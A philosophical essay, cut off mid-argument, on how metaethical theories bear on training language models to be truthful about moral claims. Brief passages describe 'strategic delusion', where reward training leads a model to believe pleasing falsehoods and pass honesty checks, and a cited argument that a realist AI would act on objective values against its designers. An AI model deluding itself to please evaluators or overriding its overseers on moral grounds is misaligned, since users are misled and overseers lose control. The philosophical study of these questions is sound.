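# Whether moral realism changes what it means to train models toward truth

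## Truthfulness, honesty and the theories of moral truth

A user might ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to judge the sentences "torturing a child for fun is wrong" or "eating meat is wrong". Developers train these models to say what is true and to say what they believe. Whether either aim extends to these sentences is partly a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realists deny this, for several different reasons.

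The two sentences have the same grammar, and a theory of what "wrong" means has to cover both. Almost everyone accepts the sentence on torture, but thoughtful people who know the same facts about farms and animals disagree about the sentence on meat. So if a difficulty arises only for the sentence on meat, it probably comes from disagreement, whereas if it arises for both, it probably comes from the nature of moral claims.

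### Two standards for what a model says

In ordinary speech "truthful" and "honest" are near synonyms. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave them separate meanings. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, whatever it believes. It is honest if it states only what it believes, whether or not that is true. For every sentence S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
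- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

They also define an undeluded system, which believes S only if S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A model can be honest without being truthful, for example when it has picked up a popular misconception and repeats it. It can also be truthful without being honest, if it states a truth it does not believe.

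Evans and colleagues point out that both definitions restrict only what a system states, so a system that never states anything satisfies them trivially. They add that developers should also want a system to state truths when someone asks for them. This matters somewhat for morality, because a model that declined every moral question would satisfy both definitions.

No system will be perfectly truthful, if only because nobody knows everything that is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood varies with the setting. Even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can fail this standard if the system expressed far more confidence than the evidence deserved.

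Evaluators judge negligence in two steps. They first estimate how likely a statement is to be false, then ask whether AI systems of the day could have noticed. In one version of the proposal, the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement counts as negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. In another, the evaluators compare the statement with what similar systems would say. Suppose an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. Whatever the system's reasons for making the claim, it is negligent if almost all other systems in the same trade would have described the hats more accurately.

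A requirement that AI systems be honest would be hard to enforce. Testing for honesty requires a way to find out what a system believes, and it is unclear what it means for a model to believe anything. A developer could also evade the test by building a system too opaque for anyone to interpret. Responsibility can be hard to assign within a complicated system, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what her colleagues know to be false.

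The reason most relevant to morality is what Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". Suppose that training rewards a system for stating some falsehood and penalises it for stating what it does not believe. The system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, and it will then pass an honesty check. Changing its belief does not help it pass a truthfulness check, which compares the statement with the world.

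To apply this argument to the sentence about meat, suppose that users like to hear that eating meat is fine, that they score a model's answers accordingly, and that the developer also checks the model for honesty. Training might well produce a model that believes eating meat is fine. That model is deluded if eating meat is wrong by some standard other than the model's own belief and the users' approval. So the case for preferring truthfulness to honesty applies to moral claims only if such a standard exists, and metaethicists disagree about what could supply one.

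Evans and colleagues do not discuss moral claims. Their account of evaluation covers factual disputes, such as what minimum wage laws do to unemployment or how common life is in the universe. They would let a system speak on questions that evaluators cannot settle, as long as it does not sound too sure. Their closest examples to ethics are the existence of God and whether someone's haircut looks good. They expect that some strict standards would bar a confident statement either way about God, and they use the haircut as an example of a white lie.

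They also avoid committing themselves to a theory of truth. They write in a footnote that they need only the principle that a statement "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. By the same formula, "eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. A realist will accept that, and so will many deflationists about truth, who think that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. But a philosopher who thinks that moral sentences are not truth-apt, or capable of being true or false, will say that the formula should not be applied to them. The formula does not settle this disagreement, so a developer who adopts the standard still has to decide whether it applies to moral sentences.

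### How developers train a model

Developers usually begin by training a model on an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, to predict each word (often a fragment of a word, strictly) from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. For a text of n words, the objective is to raise the sum of log P(word t | words 1 to t−1), for t from 1 to n.

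The objective of predicting text does not refer to truth. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model when Evans and colleagues wrote, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They argue that such answers are a sign that the model predicts well, since people do write this, and that a larger model trained only to predict would keep giving them. The same applies to moral sentences. After "torturing a child for fun is", the likely continuations are condemnations, because nearly every author would condemn it. After "eating meat is", the likely continuation depends on whether the text so far resembles an animal-rights pamphlet or a barbecue cookbook. In both cases the model has learned what people write, and a realist and an anti-realist can describe this in the same terms.

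The developer next trains the model to imitate chosen answers, using questions paired with the kind of answers it should give. This is still prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. To promote truthfulness, Evans and colleagues suggest, among other measures, giving more weight to textbooks and academic papers and including texts annotated to show which of their claims are true. For the question "is eating meat wrong?", somebody has to decide whether the example answer is yes, no, a survey of the arguments or a polite refusal. Leaving the question out is also a decision, because the model will then answer from what it learned in earlier training and whatever it generalises from the other examples.

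The last stage uses reward, a score that training by trial and error teaches a model to raise. It runs as a loop:

1. The model receives a question and produces an answer, with some variation, so that it tries out answers other than the one it currently favours.
2. A person, or a program standing in for one, scores the answer.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the loop starts again.

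Because the model is no longer copying, it can find answers that no human author would have written, and some of them may be better. The model may learn to be truthful if evaluators reliably mark down falsehoods, but it will learn to be pleasant if they mark up whatever is pleasant to read. Evans and colleagues note that judging whether a statement is true can take time and effort, while judging whether it is witty or appealing is easier, so careless scoring is likely to favor appealing answers over true ones.

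For a question about the date of a battle, an evaluator can look up the ground truth, meaning the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. There is no comparable place to look up whether eating meat is wrong. Training still requires a score for the model's answer, so someone will supply one whether or not there is a moral fact for the score to match.

### What the theories make of the two sentences

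Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines **moral realism** as two claims. The first is that people who make moral judgments purport to report facts rather than just express tastes. The second is that such facts exist, so some moral judgments are true. Some philosophers stop there, but others add further commitments, such as the claim that the facts are independent of human thought and practice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005). Most anti-realists attack this claim of independence, and it matters for a model that learns from human opinion, so the definition used from here on includes it. A realist of this sort will normally say that "torturing a child for fun is wrong" is true, and that it would remain true if everybody came to approve of the practice.

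A realist will usually say that the sentence about meat is either true or false, but needs further moral argument to say which. Realism also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that if moral facts do not depend on what we think, we could all be mistaken about them. A developer who becomes a realist therefore has moral truths to train a model toward, but does not thereby know what they are.

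**Error theorists** agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think these claims always fail because there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an atheist's view of religion, on which "God loves you" is meant to state a fact but nothing in the world makes it true. John Mackie, the Australian philosopher who named the theory in 1977, thought that moral claims commit us to objective demands, and he could find no such demands in the world. On this view both example sentences are untrue. It does not follow that torturing a child for fun is permissible, because error theorists reject moral permissibility as well as wrongness. In ordinary conversation, though, someone who says that torture is "not wrong" will seem to be allowing it, and a model trained on error theory would have to deal with listeners who draw that inference.

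**Relativists** hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's or a speaker's. "Eating meat is wrong" could then be true relative to the standards of a Jain community and false relative to those of a cattle-ranching community, and neither community would be mistaken. "Torturing a child for fun is wrong" may be true relative to every standpoint a model's users are likely to hold, but relativists will still deny that it is true independently of any standpoint.

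Not every form of relativism is anti-realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts someone as both a relativist and a realist if they believe that different duties bind different castes and that this is simply how the universe is. The relativists who matter more for AI training tie moral truth to what a group or a speaker thinks or feels, so they deny realism. Constructivists hold a similar view. On the encyclopedia's classification, they think moral facts exist but depend in some way on us, somewhat as a diamond's price depends on what people will pay for it. They need not think that these facts vary from one group to the next.

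According to **expressivists**, someone who makes a moral claim is expressing an attitude or a plan, not describing anything. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave an early version of this theory in 1936. He thought that saying "stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. On this view, "torturing a child for fun is wrong" expresses abhorrence and is neither true nor false. Two people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong have clashing attitudes, and could still disagree after agreeing on every fact about animals. The theory explains rather well why moral views tend to move people to act. It has more trouble with conditional sentences. Someone can say "if eating meat is wrong, then serving it to guests is wrong" without disapproving of anything, so it is hard to see what attitude "wrong" expresses there. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach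 problem.

**Quasi-realism**, which Simon Blackburn has developed since the 1980s, starts from expressivism and tries to earn the right to talk as realists do. A quasi-realist can say it is true that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if we all approved. On this view, these remarks also express moral attitudes and don't commit the speaker to a property of wrongness in the world. A quasi-realist argues for one side or the other about eating meat, like anybody else. Critics ask whether anything still separates the position from realism once the quasi-realist has endorsed all of the realist's sentences. This worries philosophers who want to keep the two theories apart, but it could be convenient for a developer, who works with the sentences both theories endorse.

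### How philosophers divide

In late 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers a hundred questions. It invited 7,685 of them, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey, so the figures describe the minority who chose to answer. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the metaethics question accept or lean toward moral realism, and 26% accept or lean toward anti-realism.

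A finer question, which 1,024 people answered, offered five positions and let respondents endorse more than one:

| Position | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts belong to the world that science describes) | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts exist and do not fit into that world) | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

The survey has no figure for relativism because it was not among the options. The labels are also less exact than the percentages make them look. On a separate question, 21% leaned toward non-cognitivism, the broad view that moral judgments are not the kind of thing that is true or false. That is about twice the share that chose expressivism from the list of five. The gap may be partly because different groups answered the two questions, and partly because some philosophers favor the general idea but reject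 the particular label.

PhilPapers also asked a question close to the second example sentence, whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. Among people who endorsed a single answer, 47% said yes to both, 24% would allow animal products but not meat, and 16.5% would allow neither. So 47% think eating meat is permissible and about 40% think it is not. Most of these philosophers believe that there are moral facts, but they are close to evenly split on whether the wrongness of eating meat, one of the most familiar candidates, is among them. The survey did not ask about torturing children for fun, presumably because nobody expected much disagreement.

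For a developer, the vote on meat may matter more than the vote on realism. The 62% majority for realism is too small to treat metaethics as settled, and even a unanimous vote for realism would not have settled the question about meat.

### The decisions, in order

A developer who trains a model that talks to the public will make the following decisions, deliberately or by default.

1. Does the rule against stating falsehoods apply to moral sentences at all? If it does, does "torturing a child for fun is wrong" pass?
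2. If the developer wants honesty as well, what would it be for a model to mean what it says about torture or meat?
3. Which answers to moral questions should go into the examples that the model imitates, when the people best placed to write them disagree?
4. What should evaluators reward in an answer about meat when they have no answer key, and how could anyone check afterwards that the training had worked?
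5. When a user asks, should the model state a view, or should it hedge, which means qualifying the claim by stating doubt, reporting disagreement or attributing it to a standpoint?

A realist and an anti-realist could both work from this list. Their disagreement affects training only where it leads them to write different examples, give different scores or want different replies to the user.

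## Extending a truthfulness rule to moral claims if there are moral facts

If moral realism is true, a truthfulness rule covers moral claims without a special clause. The rule requires a system's statements to be true, and for a realist, "eating meat is wrong" is either true or false, just as a sentence about minimum wage laws is. If a model tells a vegan that eating meat is wrong and tells a rancher that it isn't, it has broken the rule in one of the two conversations, even if nobody can prove which.

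Evans and colleagues propose a more practical ban on negligent falsehoods, under which overconfidence is also a failure. Suppose that moral facts exist but nothing in a model's training connects it to them. Every confident moral statement it makes is then a guess, and a careful system could have recognised it as one. Realism would then give the developer a reason to stop the model from saying confidently that torturing a child for fun is wrong. So a realist needs to know whether training can connect a model to the moral facts, which depends partly on what kind of facts they are.

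### Moral facts inside and outside science

Moral naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, which scientific methods can investigate. Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and two others developed a well-known modern version, Cornell realism, in the 1980s. Boyd compares goodness with health. Healthy people don't all look alike, but health has typical causes, such as food and water, and typical effects, such as energy and long life. We use these to judge whether someone is healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), Cornell realists think we can detect goodness in the same way, by looking for things that contribute to it, such as pleasure and honesty, and things that tend to result from it, such as human flourishing and political peace.

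Railton's account is more definite. He imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels terrible because he is dehydrated but doesn't know the cause. A fully informed Lonnie would advise him to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. Railton takes acting rightly to mean following a standard that counts everyone's interests equally. This standard can help explain events. A society that ignores some people's interests may be more prone to revolution, and its injustice would then be part of the reason for the revolution.

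A developer who accepts this could train a moral model somewhat like a medical one. The model would predict how a practice affects everyone's interests, and the developer would use observations to correct its predictions. The question about meat would largely become one about animal welfare, human health and the environment. However, no observation shows whether a hen's interests should count equally with a farmer's. Critics also doubt that the fully informed adviser is a usable standard, since someone who knew everything would be so unlike us that her advice might have little to do with our good.

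Non-naturalists, including Derek Parfit, David Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau, deny that we learn moral facts by scientific methods. Parfit argued that if a moral claim and a natural claim contained the same information, it would be trivial to say that they were equivalent, but "whatever maximises happiness is right" is not trivial. Naturalists reply that "water is H2O" is also informative, although both terms refer to the same substance. Enoch thinks that natural properties and normative ones, which concern what we have reason to do, are just too different to be identical.

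Shafer-Landau thinks we know moral facts through intuition and reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He also thinks that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts. So a philosopher can agree with naturalists about what moral facts consist of but reject their method, and the method is what matters for training. A developer who followed Shafer-Landau would teach a model to compare cases and revise principles, and no later observation would correct the result. The initial judgments would have to come from people, either directly or through text.

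### The Darwinian dilemma

People's moral judgments have an evolutionary history, and the American philosopher Sharon Street thinks this history is a serious problem for realists. The argument in Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be good, bad, right and wrong.
2. A realist must either deny or assert a connection between that influence and the independent moral truths.
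3. If there is no connection, most of our moral judgments are probably false, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If there is a connection, our ancestors must have done better at surviving and reproducing because they could grasp moral truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists are therefore stuck with either scepticism or bad science, and we should give up realism.

In support of step 1, Street points out that the most widespread moral judgments are the ones natural selection would lead us to expect. People in very different cultures think that they should care for their own children, repay help and shun those who harm them. She claims that selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly, through more basic tendencies such as a pull toward protecting one's young. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill offspring that are not their own, our considered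 moral views would probably be very different.

One reply to step 3 is that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on and correcting their moral views. Street answers that reflection always means testing some moral judgments against others. If most of the judgments we started with were mistaken, so were the ones we used as tests. This directly challenges reflective equilibrium, and hence Shafer-Landau's account of how we know moral facts.

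For step 4, Street compares two explanations of why people think they should return favours. On the realist's explanation, this is true, and noticing it benefited our ancestors. On hers, the judgment got our ancestors to return favours, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and this helped them survive whether or not the judgment was true. Her explanation is simpler, because it needs no moral truths. It also covers cases that the realist struggles to explain, such as the deep human tendency to think it right to treat outsiders worse. If we evolved to perceive moral truths, it is odd that we also evolved a strong inclination to believe something many of us now think is false.

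Naturalists can explain why our ancestors could detect natural facts about fires and predators. But they also have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, and they do so using moral judgments that natural selection has influenced. Street therefore concludes that her dilemma applies to any naturalist who thinks the answer doesn't depend on our attitudes. She doesn't count Railton's account of a person's good as realist in this sense, because what is good for someone would change if her informed desires changed.

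### The same argument about a trained model

Street's argument can be restated with training in place of natural selection. Data and reward explain nearly everything about what a model says on moral questions. This premise is firmer than Street's because developers can inspect the training process instead of speculating about prehistory. If training has no connection to moral truth, the model's moral statements are true only by luck. Realists who think there is a connection have to explain it. The wrongness of torture presumably doesn't itself make condemnations of torture easier to predict or earn them higher scores, since it is enough that authors condemn torture and evaluators approve when a model does the same.

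As it stands, though, this argument would debunk too much. Data and reward also explain why a model says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and nobody concludes that the model is guessing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses similar arguments about whether language models have minds, including the argument that a model's reports of conscious experience give us no reason to think it is conscious, because training fully explains them. A full explanation in terms of training doesn't undermine the model's date for the battle, because the battle itself helps explain why people wrote what they wrote. So the important question is whether moral facts similarly help explain human moral writing, which is Street's original question about people. A model that learned its morality from people can inherit whatever access to moral facts they have, but it can also inherit their errors,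 and the reward may add new ones.

A model might do better than its sources in two ways. First, developers, unlike natural selection, can aim at moral truth. They can favor careful moral writing over careless writing and tell evaluators to ignore what merely pleases them. But developers have to use their own moral judgment to tell which writing is careful, so Street's point about reflection applies to their choices too.

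The other is that training might filter out errors by itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model trained on these problems scored 59%, while the smaller ones did not favor the correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, every model scored below 50%, with a range of 43.5% to 48.8%. In another experiment, however, a different false rule did slightly worse than the correct one.

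The result concerns mathematics, and the models were tiny by current standards, but it suggests which moral errors would be hardest to remove. Individual authors' mistakes resemble random errors, so they might partly wash out. A bias that most authors share, such as the bias against outsiders, or a systematic error in human labels is more like a consistent false rule. A model might still correct such a bias by noticing that it fits badly with other moral truths, but only if moral truths form a coherent system. Queloz (2025) questions that assumption in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*.

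Realists have another reply to Street that looks more promising for models than for people. Natural selection didn't favor an ability to do astrophysics, but we developed one from other abilities that were useful. Perhaps moral insight developed the same way. Street responds that such a specialized ability is unlikely to arise by accident, so the realist has to explain how the earlier abilities were related to moral truth. Training a model to solve problems in science and logic may well give it general reasoning skills that nobody trained for individually. But general reasoning needs premises, so the realist would still have to explain how the source of the model's moral premises is related to moral truth.

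### Whether the third-factor reply transfers

Enoch, a non-naturalist, accepts that realists owe an explanation of why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. Usually, when beliefs match facts, either the facts cause the beliefs or the beliefs make the facts what they are. Enoch can't use either explanation, because he thinks moral facts don't cause anything and don't depend on us. So Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, looks for a third factor that explains both the beliefs and the facts.

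Natural selection pushed our ancestors toward beliefs that promoted survival. If survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good, beliefs that favor it will tend to be true, even though our ancestors didn't perceive any moral facts. We would then have a tolerable stock of starting beliefs, which reflection could improve.

One objection is that "survival is at least somewhat good" is itself a moral claim. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* identifies this as the common structure of third-factor replies, which assume a particular moral claim and use it to show that our moral beliefs are largely reliable. Someone who doubts all moral beliefs will not grant that assumption. A defender can reply that we also rely on our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable. I think this shows that some circularity is unavoidable, but the check on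 our moral beliefs would be more reassuring if it could have shown them to be unreliable.

To apply the reply to a model, a realist needs a third factor that links training to moral truth. Training selects for predicting text and pleasing evaluators rather than for the model's survival, so the direct counterpart of Enoch's premise would be "what evaluators approve of is at least somewhat good". This is much less secure than the claim about survival, since evaluators may approve of an answer about meat only because they like hearing it.

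The reply is stronger if it appeals to human judgment. The model tends to match human judgment, which tends to match the moral truth, so the model tends to match the moral truth too. But each step introduces errors. Suppose that people are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no moral questions, and that the model matches their verdict 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The model is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. To be right more often than the people it learned from, it would have to disagree with them mainly where they are wrong.

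Enoch's premise also supports one of the two example sentences more than the other. If survival is good, natural selection probably gave us roughly correct beliefs about protecting children, and a model that learned from us is probably right that torturing them is wrong. The premise gives little support to claims about eating meat, because selection would have favored ancestors who were comfortable eating nutritious animals whether or not the animals' suffering mattered.

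Pain bears on both sentences, so it might seem a better starting point. Realists often say that pain is bad by nature, whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that this depends on what they mean by pain. If a creature could be in pain and enjoy it, its pain is not obviously bad. If pain has to involve an aversion to the sensation, its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. A realist can answer that the aversion is part of the experience, not an opinion about it, and that realism requires independence only from opinions. Even if this answer works, it shows only that pain is bad for the creature that feels it. A model can learn a good deal from science about which animals feel pain and when, but it would still need the premise that their pain gives other people a reason to stop causing it.

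### Moral Twin Earth and models that learn from different texts

Naturalists face a separate problem about meaning. If moral facts are natural facts, something must make the word "wrong" refer to one natural property rather than another. Cornell realists say that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. They borrow this idea from theories of words like "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, so they are not mistaken about H2O.

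Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in 1991 that moral words don't work like this. Suppose, as in the example in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), that the property regulating our use of "right" is maximising happiness. Now imagine a Moral Twin Earth where people also use "right" to praise actions and guide their choices, but a different property regulates the word, say conformity to certain strict rules. On the Cornell theory, their word means something else. If we say that it is right to break a promise when doing so makes people happier, and they say that it isn't, both sides can be correct. But most people feel that the two sides disagree about what is right, which they could do only if they meant the same thing by the word.

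Something similar could happen with two language models. One might be trained on texts that apply "wrong" to causing suffering, and the other on texts that apply it to violating custom. The first model outputs "Eating meat is wrong," and the second outputs "Eating meat is not wrong." If the training texts fix what "wrong" means in each model's output, both statements might be true, and both models would pass a truthfulness check. A user who consulted both would reasonably think that one of the statements was false. Worse, a developer could make a model's moral statements true by changing its training texts.

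Real models learn from both sorts of text at once, so the conflict can also arise within one model. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* argues similarly that causal theories of mental content face problems even with a single person's concepts. A model may use "wrong" one way after a passage of philosophy and another way after a passage of scripture. A developer who wants to test it for contradictions must first decide whether both uses express the same concept.

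Naturalists have several replies. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd's theory, one of the original targets of the objection. Other philosophers think our intuitions about these imaginary planets are too unstable to settle anything. A naturalist could also drop the causal theory, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cornell realists also used that theory to investigate morality, by finding out what regulates our use of moral words. Without it, they need another way to tell which natural facts are the moral ones.

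The least risky course for a developer is probably to treat "wrong" as having a single function, guiding choices and assigning blame, and to treat conflicting verdicts as real disagreements, which is how users will take them anyway. But Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, does not settle what to do. If that is right, a model could follow the truthfulness rule perfectly on moral questions without resolving the practical question that led someone to ask.

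### Testing what an untaught model would conclude

Some of these disputes could in principle lead to different predictions about AI systems. In *Moral realism and AI alignment*, Oesterheld (2018) argues that this gives even non-realists a reason to welcome alignment research inspired by realism, because such research would bypass the philosophical disagreements about realism and help resolve the non-philosophical ones. Alignment here means getting AI systems to act on the right values, and Oesterheld uses "moral realism" loosely, to mean roughly that moral claims can be true or false.

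Experiments on models are unlikely to settle the philosophical disagreement over whether wrongness is independent of all our attitudes. But a realist who expects a capable reasoner to reach recognisable moral conclusions without being taught them can try to build such a system, and a non-realist can learn from the attempt without first conceding anything about metaethics.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Realism alone doesn't support that prediction. On Railton's view, for instance, someone who doesn't care about the moral standard may have no reason to follow it, so a system could know every moral fact and have no motivation to act on them. A truthfulness rule only requires the model to state the moral facts correctly. The model might still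 contradict its designers by doing so, and a developer who has adopted the rule on realist grounds would have to allow that.

One proposal for a test would keep ethical dilemmas out of a model's later training and see which moral claims it reaches by reasoning. It has four steps:

1. Start with a model that has only learned to predict text, ideally from a collection without moral philosophy or politics.
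2. Train it to reason on problems from science and everyday life, including problems that call for guesswork, but not on ethical dilemmas.
3. Ask it to make the best case that some things really matter and the best case that good and bad are human inventions, to decide between them, and to suggest how to change itself in light of its reasoning.
4. Make the change if it seems sensible, and repeat until further changes make little difference.

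So far the proposer has tried only step 3, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had already been through ordinary training. Its answer was that once conscious beings exist, there are real facts about what is good or bad for them, and that evolutionary arguments should make us cautious about our moral intuitions but don't show that there are no moral facts. This position is respectable, but a model trained on existing philosophy could assemble it from that material. The trial shows that the question produces a coherent answer, but it provides almost no evidence about what a model would conclude without moral instruction.

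The full test would be more informative but hard to run cleanly, because novels, court reports and advice columns are full of moral judgments, and even words such as "cruel" and "betray" express them. If the developer leaves all this in, the model will already have learned moral judgments from it, but if she takes it all out, the model may not understand the question.

A negative result would also be ambiguous. Suppose the model found no reason to condemn torture. A non-naturalist like Shafer-Landau could say that it had been deprived of the intuitions from which moral reflection begins, much as a blind person lacks evidence about color. A naturalist could say that it knew all the relevant facts about suffering but had never learned which of them "wrong" refers to. An anti-realist would find the result unsurprising. The result would be most telling if the model reached specific, unexpected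 moral conclusions that people found convincing on reflection, though even this might show only that it had reasoned well from attitudes implicit in its data.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes a less demanding experiment that uses ordinary text. It took models that had learned only to predict text and drew moral judgments from them without human supervision, using an algorithm that looks for internally coherent labels. These judgments beat those of both the unaided models and chatbots on two collections of moral questions, and training on the labels worked at least as well as training on human labels. Evidently these models contain a good deal of moral information before anyone trains them on chosen moral answers. But because they learned from human writing, the experiment shows only that a model can recover a moral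 outlook from its data. It doesn't show that the model has any more access to moral facts than the people who wrote the data.

### What agreement between models would show

Agreement among many models might give a realist better evidence for a moral claim than one model's conclusion, but that depends on the models being independent. When several scientists measure the same quantity independently and get the same result, the best explanation is usually that the result is right. Models mostly aren't independent of one another, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) links the similarity of their answers to overlapping collections of web text, similar designs and similar training methods.

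*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on questions with known answers, models often make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. In one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

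Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If there are moral facts and two models each get 20% of yes-or-no moral questions wrong, with independent errors, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to measure correlation, and found 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With those figures, models that agree would be right about 88% of the time if they came from the same family and 89% if they came from different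 ones. If the two models always made the same errors, they would be right 80% of the time, the same as one model alone. Choosing models from different families therefore helps very little. The 20% is also only an assumption, because nobody knows how often models are wrong about moral questions.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A realist could do the same with "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong". A relativist would first ask whether both answers were relative to the same standpoint. But the check catches only contradictions, so two models that consistently say that eating meat is not wrong will pass it whether or not they are right.

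Models disagree about morality more than their shared data might suggest. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral considerations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study of everyday dilemmas from Reddit in which agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because in another study MINT Lab describes, leading models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of one dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

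This counts against the simple prediction that more capable models will converge on the moral truth, but not much against realism, since later training can make models' moral views diverge, just as upbringing does with people's. Agreement wouldn't always support realism either. Models would agree that torturing a child for fun is wrong whether they were tracking a moral fact or copying their training data, so their agreement doesn't help us tell which they are doing. Agreement that eating meat is wrong would be more informative if the models had learned from separate collections of text, in different languages, whose writers mostly thought it was fine. Even then, a constructivist could explain the result without independent moral facts, by saying that any careful reasoner who starts from broadly human concerns will reach the same conclusion.

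## Extending the rule if moral claims are false, or true only relative to a standpoint

An error theorist would say that no method of training could connect a model to the moral facts, because there aren't any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains Mackie's two arguments that there are no moral facts. One starts from moral disagreement. Some cultures insist on monogamy and others don't, and Mackie found it hard to believe that one culture had discovered the moral facts about marriage and the other had missed them. He thought it more likely that monogamy took hold in one place for ordinary historical reasons, and that people there came to approve of how they lived. Realists reply that such cultures may agree on deeper principles, or that the disagreement can be explained well even if there are moral facts.

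Mackie's other argument is that moral facts would be too strange to exist. "Don't murder children" applies even to someone who enjoys murdering children and would get nothing he wants by obeying. Mackie thought that such a demand, if it existed independently of us, would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect it. He accepted demands that come from human institutions, such as chess or promising, and rejected only those whose authority doesn't depend on any institution.

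The argument from disagreement works better for eating meat than for torturing a child, which almost everyone condemns. The argument from strangeness applies to both. A critic can answer it by denying that morality involves the supposedly strange demands, or by denying that they are strange. Mackie named error theory, but whether he held it is disputed. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* challenges the standard interpretation that he thought moral values would have to be objective to exist at all.

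### What a strict rule would forbid

Under a strict truthfulness rule, a model may state a sentence only if it is true. If error theory is correct, "torturing a child for fun is wrong" is not true, so the model must not state it. The model may still say that nearly everyone condemns torture, or that Augustine thought it wrong to steal pears, since neither sentence implies that anything is actually wrong.

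A ban on negligent falsehoods would have the same effect only if evaluators were confident of error theory. An evaluator who gave it only some credence would become slightly less confident in every moral claim.

It might seem that if "torture is wrong" is false, then "torture is not wrong" must be true. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, discuss an attempt to turn this into a refutation of error theory. Applied to torture, it runs as follows:

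1. According to error theory, "torturing a child for fun is impermissible" is false.
2. For any claim, either the claim or its negation holds. So torturing a child for fun is not impermissible.
3. Every action is either permissible or impermissible. So torturing a child for fun is permissible.
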